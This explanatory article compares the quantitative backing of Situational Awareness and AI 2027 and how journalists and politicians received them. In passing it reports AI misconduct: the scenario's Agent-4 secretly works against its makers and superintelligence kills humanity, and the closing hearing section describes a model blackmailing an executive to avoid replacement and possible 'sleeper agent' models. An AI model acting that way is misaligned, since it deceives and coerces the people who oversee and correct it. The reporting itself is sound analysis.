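# How AI 2027 and Situational Awareness Were Received as Quantitative Forecasts

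## What did Situational Awareness and AI 2027 claim, and what numbers did they offer?

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence that drew readers well beyond the AI field. *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive by 2027. He defined AGI as a system able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, tells a dated story in which AI systems overtake human ability during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030.

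Situational Awareness and AI 2027 both came with quantitative backing, meaning the data, trend lines, models and code that a forecaster offers in support of a story. Journalists, politicians and other forecasters have since argued about how well that backing supports the forecasts.

### Counting the OOMs

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays, 165 pages long as a PDF. It begins with the technical case for AGI, then covers trillion-dollar computing clusters, security at AI companies, the control of systems smarter than people, and the contest between democracies and their rivals. His date for AGI rests mostly on the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, and on a method he called "counting the OOMs". An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a tenfold increase. When gains multiply, their OOMs add, so a threefold gain (about half an OOM) and a hundredfold gain (two OOMs) together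 make about two and a half OOMs.

Aschenbrenner counted two kinds of gain in these units: the computing power that companies spend on training a model, and algorithmic efficiency. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half. For algorithmic efficiency, if a better training method reached the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, he counted it as ten times more computing power. The product of the two gains is "effective compute". He acknowledged that his evidence for algorithmic efficiency was thinner. The best data came from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, where efficiency improved by roughly 0.5 OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars, and the leading companies had stopped publishing what they knew.

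Half an OOM a year from each of the two sources adds up to one OOM a year, a tenfold increase. Over the four years from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027, that comes to four OOMs, or 10,000 times the effective compute.

Aschenbrenner's own headline figure was ten times larger. His best guess was about five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold increase, within a range of three to six. Comparing his components shows where the extra factor of ten has to come from.

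| Source of growth, in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Trend rates over four years | Aschenbrenner's range to end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2 | 2 "very likely", 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 4 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

The trend rates alone give only four OOMs. Reaching five requires either that the largest training cluster approach the upper figure, which Situational Awareness priced at more than $100 billion, or that algorithms improve faster than they had been. The difference matters for the essay's central comparison, which predicted another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The essay put that earlier jump at 4.5 to 6 OOMs, so four would be slightly too few to match it. To illustrate five OOMs, the essay said that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train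 its equal in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so the example is consistent with five OOMs. At four, the run would take around a quarter of an hour.

Aschenbrenner left his third ingredient, "unhobbling", out of the sum. The term covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as prompting it to reason step by step, giving it tools, or training it on human feedback. He called this the hardest category to quantify and gave examples instead of a rate. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the underlying GPT-4 model scored 5%, the released version 20%, and later versions with better training and tools nearly 40%. An Epoch AI survey had estimated that such techniques gave gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more effective compute on many benchmarks.

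The boldest of these examples concerns thinking time. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), which Aschenbrenner compared to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. That would take four OOMs more computing when the model is used, and he suggested, based on an experiment with the board game Hex, that it might be worth about three OOMs of extra training. If so, this one change would rival the whole computing build-up in the table. He presented this gain as conditional, and applying the Hex result to language models is a guess.

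Aschenbrenner used an analogy with schooling to get from effective compute to an AI researcher. He compared GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size should lead to something like a PhD or an expert, and that unhobbling should turn that expert from a chatbot into a colleague who works alone for weeks. He conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". Although the OOMs are measurements or estimates of measurable things, no measurement in the chapter establishes how many of them separate a high-school student from a researcher, and the conclusion depends on that distance as much as on how fast effective compute grows.

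After 2027, Situational Awareness expects millions of automated AI researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Its confidence in the 2027 date varies across the chapter on AGI timelines. The chapter opens by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and says near the end that the world is "on course" for it. In between, it acknowledges that internet text for training might run out and that progress could stall, and it calls the error bars large.

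### A story with a control panel

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a narrative in dated chapters about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wanted it to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible" and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. They wrote each period in turn, asking what would happen next, then threw the draft away and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

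In AI 2027's scenario, AI agents are unreliable in 2025 and then become useful for AI research. By early 2026 the fictional company OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI help, which AI 2027 calls an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5. In 2027 the multiplier rises to about 3 in January, 4 in March, 10 in June and 50 in September. China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of one OpenBrain model in February. By September OpenBrain has a system, Agent-4, that is better at AI research than any human and secretly works against its makers. A whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 in October, and the scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on and superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons and almost nobody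 survives. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control. AI 2027 recommends neither path.

AI 2027 gives figures throughout its story. In an introduction reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kokotajlo urged people to read it on the website for its "sliding dashboard", a side panel that updates statistics for the fictional world as the reader scrolls. For late 2026, the panel shows $1 trillion of global AI capital expenditure, AI drawing 38 gigawatts of peak power worldwide and using 2.5% of American power capacity, and OpenBrain earning $35 billion a year. The notes include forecasts that could be checked within months, such as mid-2025 coding agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

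Five research supplements accompany the AI 2027 scenario, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI improves once it can automate its own research), the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. The timelines supplement also links to the code for its simulation. AI 2027 describes its forecast as better supported up to the end of 2026, a period for which it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing, algorithms and benchmarks. In the scenario, AI starts to speed up its own development in 2027, and AI 2027 calls events from then on much less predictable. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the foreword to the PDF edition that "much of this is guesswork".

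### How the timelines model reaches a date

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on one milestone, the superhuman coder, which OpenBrain builds in March 2027. The story describes this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), defines it more strictly. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must on average finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with four others, worked on the supplement with Nikola Jurkovic and professional forecasters from FutureSearch. *Timelines Forecast* estimates the arrival date by two methods.

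Their simpler method starts from METR's measure of time horizons. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. In March 2025 the longest was 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 and roughly twice as fast from 2024, though the faster rate rested on few data points. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, defended starting there: "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start."

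Turning that line into a date requires an endpoint and a speed. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years of human work, and he thought it 80% likely that the true value lay between one month and 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was six weeks. For speed, they used a doubling time of 4.5 months. With Lifland's central values, going from 15 minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each takes about sixteen doublings, or six years, which would end in 2031.

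Two further assumptions bring the date forward. The first is that AI tools speed up AI research along the way. The second is that growth may be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance and in that case made every doubling 10% shorter than the last. The forecast also added a few months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than they release. The simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges and collects the resulting dates.

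The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with RE-Bench, a set of tasks that resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies, such as writing scripts to train models. Humans given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI stood at about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best humans, and an S-shaped curve through past records reached it in 2026. An AI that saturates RE-Bench still cannot do the real job, so they listed what would be missing and estimated the months needed to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's central estimates were:

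- 18 months for longer tasks
- 3 for large codebases
- 6 for working without ready-made feedback
- 1.4 for handling parallel projects
- 1.7 for specialised skills
- 6.9 for cost and speed
- 5.5 for whatever they had not thought of

These gaps add up to about three and a half years, which the simulation again shortens to allow for AI's help. AI 2027 had better data for the longer-task and cost gaps than for the others, which it says were estimated much less rigorously.

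Their published results, as median years with 80% intervals, were these:

| Forecaster (April 2025) | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
| FutureSearch forecasters | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

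The last column gives each forecaster's judgement after allowing for what the models leave out, and every forecaster's date is later than the models' dates. Lifland explained why in the AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, saying that he gave some weight to the possibility that the model rested on confused thinking, used a poor framework or missed important factors. The story's date is close to the raw output of the time-horizon method and three years earlier than the supplement's first author believed.

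### Why 2027, if the authors expected later?

The year in AI 2027's title is a mode, the single most likely date. A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. The two differ when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 12% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the remaining 41% over later decades. Her mode is 2027, but she gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of that year, and her median falls in 2029.

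The AI 2027 team's timelines changed while they wrote. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the first draft began in January 2024. By February 2025 it was 2028, mainly, he said at the time, because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had persuaded him. Early versions of the same model moved Lifland's median earlier, from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 that December. At publication, his median was 2030 for the superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started. He says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, knowing that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

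At launch, *AI 2027* called its scenario a "best guess" and added in a footnote that Kokotajlo and colleagues had somewhat later median dates for AGI, and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He and other members had later medians, and he suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would put the chance of events moving at least that quickly at about one in five.

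AI 2027 uses a mode for its starting date but a median for the pace of progress after it. A fold-out box describes the speed of progress during 2027, from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans, as roughly a median guess that could be five times too fast or too slow. A reader who opened the box but skipped the footnote could easily take the whole calendar for a central expectation. A note added to the foreword in November 2025 states that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were somewhat later.

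### Who was speaking

Readers also had reasons to listen that were unrelated to doubling times. Both lead authors had worked at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen as valedictorian, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of university course slides, describes as working to keep AI systems much smarter than humans within human intent. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says this was for seeking outside comments on a safety document, which the company regarded as leaking sensitive information. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he had a financial as well as a reputational stake in the forecast.

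Kokotajlo had an earlier forecast that people could check. In August 2021 he published a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", with a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. AI 2027 credits the post with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs, and the practice of giving models more computing power while they answer, all more than a year before ChatGPT. It also says the post got many things wrong. Astral Codex Ten lists some of the misses: the chip controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI-written propaganda failed to appear. He expected the first two developments too late, though critics would accuse him of expecting things too soon. The post was only one forecast, and it covered a period before AI was supposed to start improving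 itself, so its good record is weaker evidence about 2027 and after.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after the post, and he left in 2024 in a public break that the *New York Times* covered. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting tournament. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware. Alexander, already a widely read blogger, volunteered to rewrite the material in an engaging style.

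Situational Awareness argues from trend lines in its main text, so a reader who doubts the result can change the doubtful term and redo the addition on paper. AI 2027 tells a story in its main text and gives its figures alongside, in the panel, the notes and the fold-out boxes. The simulation that estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive is in an appendix, and anyone who wants to test the date has to work through a table of probability ranges and run the code.

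## How did the press describe the research behind the two forecasts?

Many people heard about *AI 2027* from a newspaper, podcast or video and did not read its research supplements. In a blog post a few weeks after the launch, AI 2027's team reported its own count of almost a million visitors to the website, but gave no separate figure for the supplements. It also reported 166,000 views of the interview that Kokotajlo and Alexander gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and promotes work on AI risk, repeated the figure of about a million when its own podcast interviewed Kokotajlo. It added that video adaptations, one of which it had made itself, had drawn millions of views.

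People who read only the press coverage learned the case for the forecast from what journalists reported. How much they learned depends on which numbers journalists repeated, whether they described the supporting research or only mentioned it, whether they distinguished the most likely year from the median, and whether they quoted a critic on the evidence.

### The New York Times

Kevin Roose's article appeared in the New York Times on 3 April 2025, the day *AI 2027* came out. The Star in Malaysia also ran the full text, under the title *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*. Roose called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction", and he supported "rigorously researched" mostly by describing the group's effort and reputation. He wrote that the group had spent nearly a year honing hundreds of predictions, that Lifland had a record of accurate forecasting, and that a number of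 Kokotajlo's predictions from 2021 had proved prescient. He did not mention the five supplements, so his readers did not learn what the research consisted of.

Most of the numbers Roose repeated were the forecast's results. Kokotajlo wrote the milestones on a whiteboard for him: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of the year, a superintelligent one in late 2027 or early 2028, and artificial superintelligence soon after. Roose added that, in the scenario, a year's worth of research breakthroughs happens every week by late 2027. He also reported a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, a figure Kokotajlo had given him the year before and which does not come from the timelines model. He left out the forecast's inputs, which were the 15-minute time horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon a superhuman coder would need, so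 readers who found early 2027 implausible could not tell which assumption to doubt.

Roose wrote that AI 2027 predicted AI would pass human-level intelligence in the next two to three years. That fits Kokotajlo's median but not Lifland's median of 2031, though Roose interviewed both. Kokotajlo was partly responsible for blurring this difference, since he told Roose "we predict" and gave the date as the end of 2027 "or so".

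Roose quoted a critic, Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who had reviewed the report and said the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". The quotation doesn't show whether he objected to the benchmark data, the way the team extended them or the whole idea of superintelligence. Roose himself was not convinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills that general intelligence needs, and he was wary of forecasts that assume smooth, exponential progress with no major bottlenecks. The timelines model allows for faster growth than he suggested, since Lifland gave a 45% chance to growth faster than exponential, but it also accounts for bottlenecks, and half of it consists of estimates of how long particular ones would take to clear.

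Roose's New York Times article was more mixed than the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later suggested. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus described the scenario as "lauded by The New York Times". Roose thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing and agreed that powerful AI was coming soon, but he also included Farhadi's dismissal, called some of the group's views extreme and disagreed with some of its predictions.

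Six weeks after Roose's article, the Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, which the Times ran under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Near the start, Kokotajlo said that the scenario had been a best guess, that events could go faster or slower, and that he now thought it would probably be "more like 2028". Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilization, and the two returned to the scenario's calendar. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by February, before he published a story set in 2027, but the exchange led listeners to hear the later date as a new revision.

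Douthat brought in no outside critic and did his own "pressure testing." His sharpest disagreement was about robots. Even if a superintelligence designed the perfect robot plumber, he said, somebody would still need land, supply chains and permission to build the factories, and he would bet on five to ten years between the design and mass production. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but guessed it would go substantially faster, because governments afraid of falling behind China would set up special economic zones free of red tape. Later he explained some of the team's reasoning. The United States took a couple of years to turn car factories into bomber factories during the Second World War, and the team supposed that superintelligences, which would outdo the best humans, might manage a similar conversion to robot production in less than a year, maybe six months. The six-month figure was a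 judgement rather than a historical fact like the wartime one, and Douthat did not ask how the team had got from one to the other.

Douthat also asked whether hallucination, in which a model makes things up, might be a sign of trade-offs that would limit progress, since a recent Times story had reported that newer models were better at maths but hallucinated more. Kokotajlo agreed that progress would not be smooth. They gave the date little scrutiny. Douthat said he wanted to test the larger story whether it happened in 2027 or 2037, and neither man mentioned a benchmark or a doubling time.

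The day after the interview, the Times published an article headlined "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon". UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) called the interview and the article "radically contrastive". The lab's only remark about *AI 2027* itself was that the website's design was amazing.

### Magazines, news sites and video

A week after the forecast launched, Brian Chau attacked it in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. He described the report as "full of graphs and dashboards" and written like a doomsday thriller, but he treated the graphs as part of the sales pitch. He argued that the projections assume AI progress will keep compounding at a fixed or faster rate without interruption, whereas research fields from physics to antibiotics have run into diminishing returns.

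Chau supported this with a point from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose the computing power that different tasks require is log-normally distributed, so the number of OOMs each needs follows a bell curve. Exponential growth in computing power then moves along that curve at a constant speed. Past the crowded middle, each further tenfold increase unlocks fewer tasks. This is a serious reason not to read too much into a straight line, but Chau cited only unspecified "preliminary evidence" that AI has reached the thin end of the curve. He also presented as a fixed assumption what the supplement treats as a probability. Lifland's 80% interval for the superhuman coder runs past 2050, which leaves plenty of room for a slowdown.

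News reports were shorter and less hostile. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology news site Digit, reported that superintelligence might be two years away "according to a new model". The timelines model only forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, and a separate supplement on takeoff estimates the time from there to superintelligence. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* borrowed Marcus's phrase "scary and vivid" and said that superintelligence could emerge by 2027. Kelsey Piper's article for Vox, which also circulates as QOSHE's *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025), opened by asking readers to imagine a few more years of the progress that had taken AI from writing a few reasonable sentences to writing passable think-tank reports. The opening conveys the logic of extending a trend but gives no rate.

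In June, Ethan Zuckerman discussed the scenario in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) without mentioning any research behind it. He introduced it as an example of how bold claims attract attention, and gave its prediction as AI agents better than humans at virtually everything within two years. He contrasted it with *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform most fields. Zuckerman added that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said nine years earlier that people should stop training radiologists, yet the Mayo Clinic has since adopted AI aggressively and employs 55% more of them. This is good evidence of how slowly a technology spreads through a profession, but it is less relevant to *AI 2027*, where most of the acceleration happens inside one company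 before the public has the models.

BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute video from August, used AI-generated scenes to act out the story and described its source as a "research paper". The numbers in the narration are plot details: 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, and a Chinese rival two months behind. A critic told the programme that the scenario was not impossible but was extremely unlikely to happen soon, and that its vividness was useful because it made people think. BBC World Service then reported a complaint that the paper "fails to detail" how the AI agents make such huge leaps in intelligence, which implied that it offered no explanation. The takeoff supplement does offer one, though readers may find it unconvincing.

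The explainer from 80,000 Hours was much warmer. Its narrator, Aric Floyd, called *AI 2027* a "thoroughly researched report" from a very impressive group, and said it was worth listening to because of Kokotajlo's record since 2021. Floyd also tried to explain why AI progress speeds up in the forecast. He said each generation of AI helps to build a better one, and compared the effect to March 2020, when COVID-19 infections were doubling about every three days. But growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, and the scenario assumes superexponential growth.

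### What happened to the dates

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030. Chau quoted the passage word for word. Zuckerman and the BBC's narrator both put the attack in the mid-2030s, while the text accompanying the BBC video said that AI would go rogue in 2027 and cause extinction "within a decade". Free Press Journal covered the video for Indian readers in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, which credited the paper with "meticulous detail" and said it predicted the destruction of humanity by 2037, apparently by adding the BBC's decade to 2027. That date is seven years later than the one in the scenario, though no one had changed the scenario's assumptions.

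None of these writers told readers that 2027 was a mode. Audiences were more likely to get the idea from the team itself. On the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo called the scenario one of many possible futures and "the one that seems most likely to us", which is a fair plain-language definition of a mode. The team's post on reactions also explained why their medians were later than the mode. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a market crash, a 30% chance of a war over Taiwan and a 30% chance of serious public unrest. Each is less likely than not, so none of them belongs in the single most plausible story. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The most likely story is therefore smoother and faster than most possible futures. This was the team's clearest account of the gap in those weeks, and it appeared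 on their blog in a reply to somebody else's alternative scenario. When Kokotajlo later pushed his dates back, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

### An essay on Situational Awareness

Roose's article on *AI 2027* also mentioned *Situational Awareness*, calling it a manifesto "widely read in policy circles", but gave none of its figures. The New Atlantis devoted an essay to those figures in 2025. The essayist conceded that Aschenbrenner might well be wrong, but thought his warning deserved attention, especially because the argument was "so straightforward". The essay reduced the count of orders of magnitude (OOMs) to a single inference, that a past gain of five would be followed by another five by 2027. This simplicity makes the argument easy to check, though no more likely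 to be true, and the essayist did check some of it.

The essayist first considered money. The companies behind Stargate, a data-centre project that President Trump announced in January 2025, had committed $500 billion over four years, which the essayist rounded to $100 billion a year. The essayist said Aschenbrenner's forecast needed a trillion dollars a year, so investment was ten times too small and "not presently on trend". The Manhattan and Apollo projects each peaked at 0.4% of American GDP, about $100 billion today, and the essayist thought another tenfold increase was probably possible. The trillion-dollar requirement seems too high for the 2027 date, because *Situational Awareness* priced the training cluster behind its upper figure for 2027 at something over $100 billion, roughly a year of Stargate spending.

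The essayist cited Epoch AI's finding that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. That is 0.40 to 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6 to 1.8 over four years, a little below Aschenbrenner's best guess of two. The essay also applied his estimate that humans think at 100 tokens a minute to OpenAI's newer o1 model. The model could produce at most 100,000 tokens, equivalent to about 1,000 minutes, or two working days, of concentrated human thought.

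Aschenbrenner gave a range for each jump, but the essayist replaced both with five, which makes past and future match exactly and the forecast look firmer than it was. The essay's deepest objection, by its own account, was that computer scientists tend to reduce "general intelligence" to success on exams and coding problems. This objection concerns the weakest link in the argument, the step from effective compute to human-like ability, but the essayist left it for a later instalment.

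### The coverage compared

| Article | Numbers repeated | Supporting research | Median and mode | Critic on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times, April 2025 | Milestone dates, 70% risk, a year of research a week | Effort and track record | Not separated | Farhadi, without specifics |
| City Journal, April 2025 | Extinction in mid-2030 | Mentions graphs and dashboards | Not separated | The writer, on compounding growth |
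| Douthat, New York Times, May 2025 | 2027, 2028, factory conversion times | One wartime comparison, from Kokotajlo | "More like 2028" | None apart from the host |
| Prospect, June 2025 | "Within two years" | Not mentioned | Not separated | Narayanan and Kapoor, on the spread of AI |
| BBC World Service, August 2025 | Copies and speed of Agent-3 | Calls it a research paper | Not separated | One on likelihood; complaint of missing detail |
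| The New Atlantis, 2025, on *Situational Awareness* | Five OOMs, cost, tokens | Follows the argument step by step | Range of OOMs dropped | The essayist |

Six pieces are too few to estimate proportions for the press as a whole. All six are in English, and the reference list of the *AI Futures Project* article in Kris Yotam's wiki includes others, such as an article by Matteo Wong in The Atlantic. The contrast between the two forecasts is even less certain. One magazine essay cannot represent the 2024 news coverage of *Situational Awareness*, and an essayist with several thousand words has room for arithmetic that a news reporter lacks. The table also shows only what journalists told their audiences. Roose may have read every supplement and decided that general readers would not want them.

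### Outside the newspapers

Newsletter writers and YouTubers did open the supplements in the same weeks, and they raised different kinds of objections. Azeem Azhar, of the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge data centre by 15 to 17% or more. In its post on reactions, AI 2027's team accepted the figure but replied that the computing power behind the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 16% loss of computing power takes about six weeks to make up, and the team allowed for a delay of perhaps a few months.

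Steve Newman noted that, in the takeoff supplement, the team expected full superintelligence to take about a hundred years of research at the ordinary human pace, which AI's help was supposed to compress to about a year. He objected with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If 2% of AI research cannot be sped up, the whole can go at most 50 times faster, however fast the rest becomes. The team endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that the supplement assumes an AI better than the best human researchers at everything, so no task is left that only humans can do. Greenblatt conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck.

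Philip, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, had said that AI would score well on benchmarks long before it could do useful work. Lifland answered in the comments that the timelines supplement estimated that gap. Philip, who had already read the supplement, replied that it ignored two of his four main concerns and ruled out a third by assuming that nothing external would interrupt funding or chip supply. He also objected to the model's use of an 80% success rate to measure time horizons, saying that a system that fails one time in five would be "shockingly unreliable" for anything fully autonomous.

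## What did politicians and officials take from them?

Seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) interviewed him in Rome for the New York Times podcast that had featured Kokotajlo six days earlier, and AI came up near the end.

### Vance and the question of a pause

Douthat asked Vance how likely AI was to transform the economy during his time in office, and how much he worried about the downsides, given that the podcast's last guest had been "making prophecies of imminent AI-driven doom". Vance was relaxed about jobs. He said new technology had mostly made workers more productive, and he accepted Douthat's description of his forecast as a "relatively slow pace of change". He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, and about a world without cybersecurity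 in which nobody's bank account is safe. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat said Vance had got the gist and moved on to another question.

Douthat's last question about AI was whether the American government could pause if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether China would pause too, because if it didn't, everyone might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Catholic Church would.

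Vance gave no title, date, model or probability. Douthat's previous guest was Kokotajlo, so the paper was almost certainly AI 2027, but Vance did not say which part of it had stayed with him.

Followers of the forecast drew opposite conclusions from Vance's answer about a pause. Some thought AI 2027 had failed to persuade one of its most important readers, because he still saw a pause mainly as something that might hurt America in a race with China. Others replied that Washington had treated new technologies as contests with China for more than a decade, so a vice president who did not dismiss a pause outright was a remarkable result for one piece of writing.

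The interview gives little support to either side. Douthat raised both the pause and the loss of control, so Vance's willingness to discuss them is weak evidence of what he had learned from reading. Measuring the effect of AI 2027 on him would require knowing what he thought of a pause before he read it.

Vance's reason for hesitating is also close to the plot of AI 2027, in which OpenBrain must decide whether to slow down and the argument for pressing on is that it could lose its short lead over its Chinese rival. Vance could just as easily have taken the idea of a race from the story as have held it already. He didn't mention that in the story, pressing on ends in human extinction even though America is ahead. The optimists are right that he treated the question as open, but of the two dangers that make it hard, he described only that of falling behind China.

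Vance's remarks on the economy are easier to compare with the forecast. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, more than a year before his term ends. A reader who accepted that timeline would hardly expect slow change. In *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, published on Slow Boring, the columnist Matthew Yglesias criticised this part of the interview and did not discuss the pause. Vance had argued that there are more bank tellers today than when the cash machine was invented. Yglesias pointed out that the number peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He still gave Vance credit for engaging with AI more than Trump or most Democrats had.

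### Congress and the House of Lords

A month later, the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) held a hearing on AI. Nobody in the transcript names AI 2027 or *Situational Awareness*, but several members raised ideas central to them (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, in ways people sometimes could not control. He asked how America could harness this while keeping China from doing the same. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with could emerge if any country, including America, lost control.

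These questions could have come from either forecast, but other possible sources came up at the hearing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, testified about an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had already read about the experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether Chinese models could act one way for months and then another. Clark said that such a "sleeper agent" was possible and very hard to detect, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate AI breaking free of human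 control.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works on AI policy, gave the committee the argument closest to AI 2027's. He said that America was in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and another towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. His "red line" was an AI that could build its own successors. He attributed the expectation that such systems would come soon to what people call "the San Francisco consensus", a belief with many sources. Transformer's newsletter report on the hearing, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, credited lawmakers with "a level of situational awareness that would have been unthinkable just months ago". The newsletter chose that wording, which may allude to Aschenbrenner's title.

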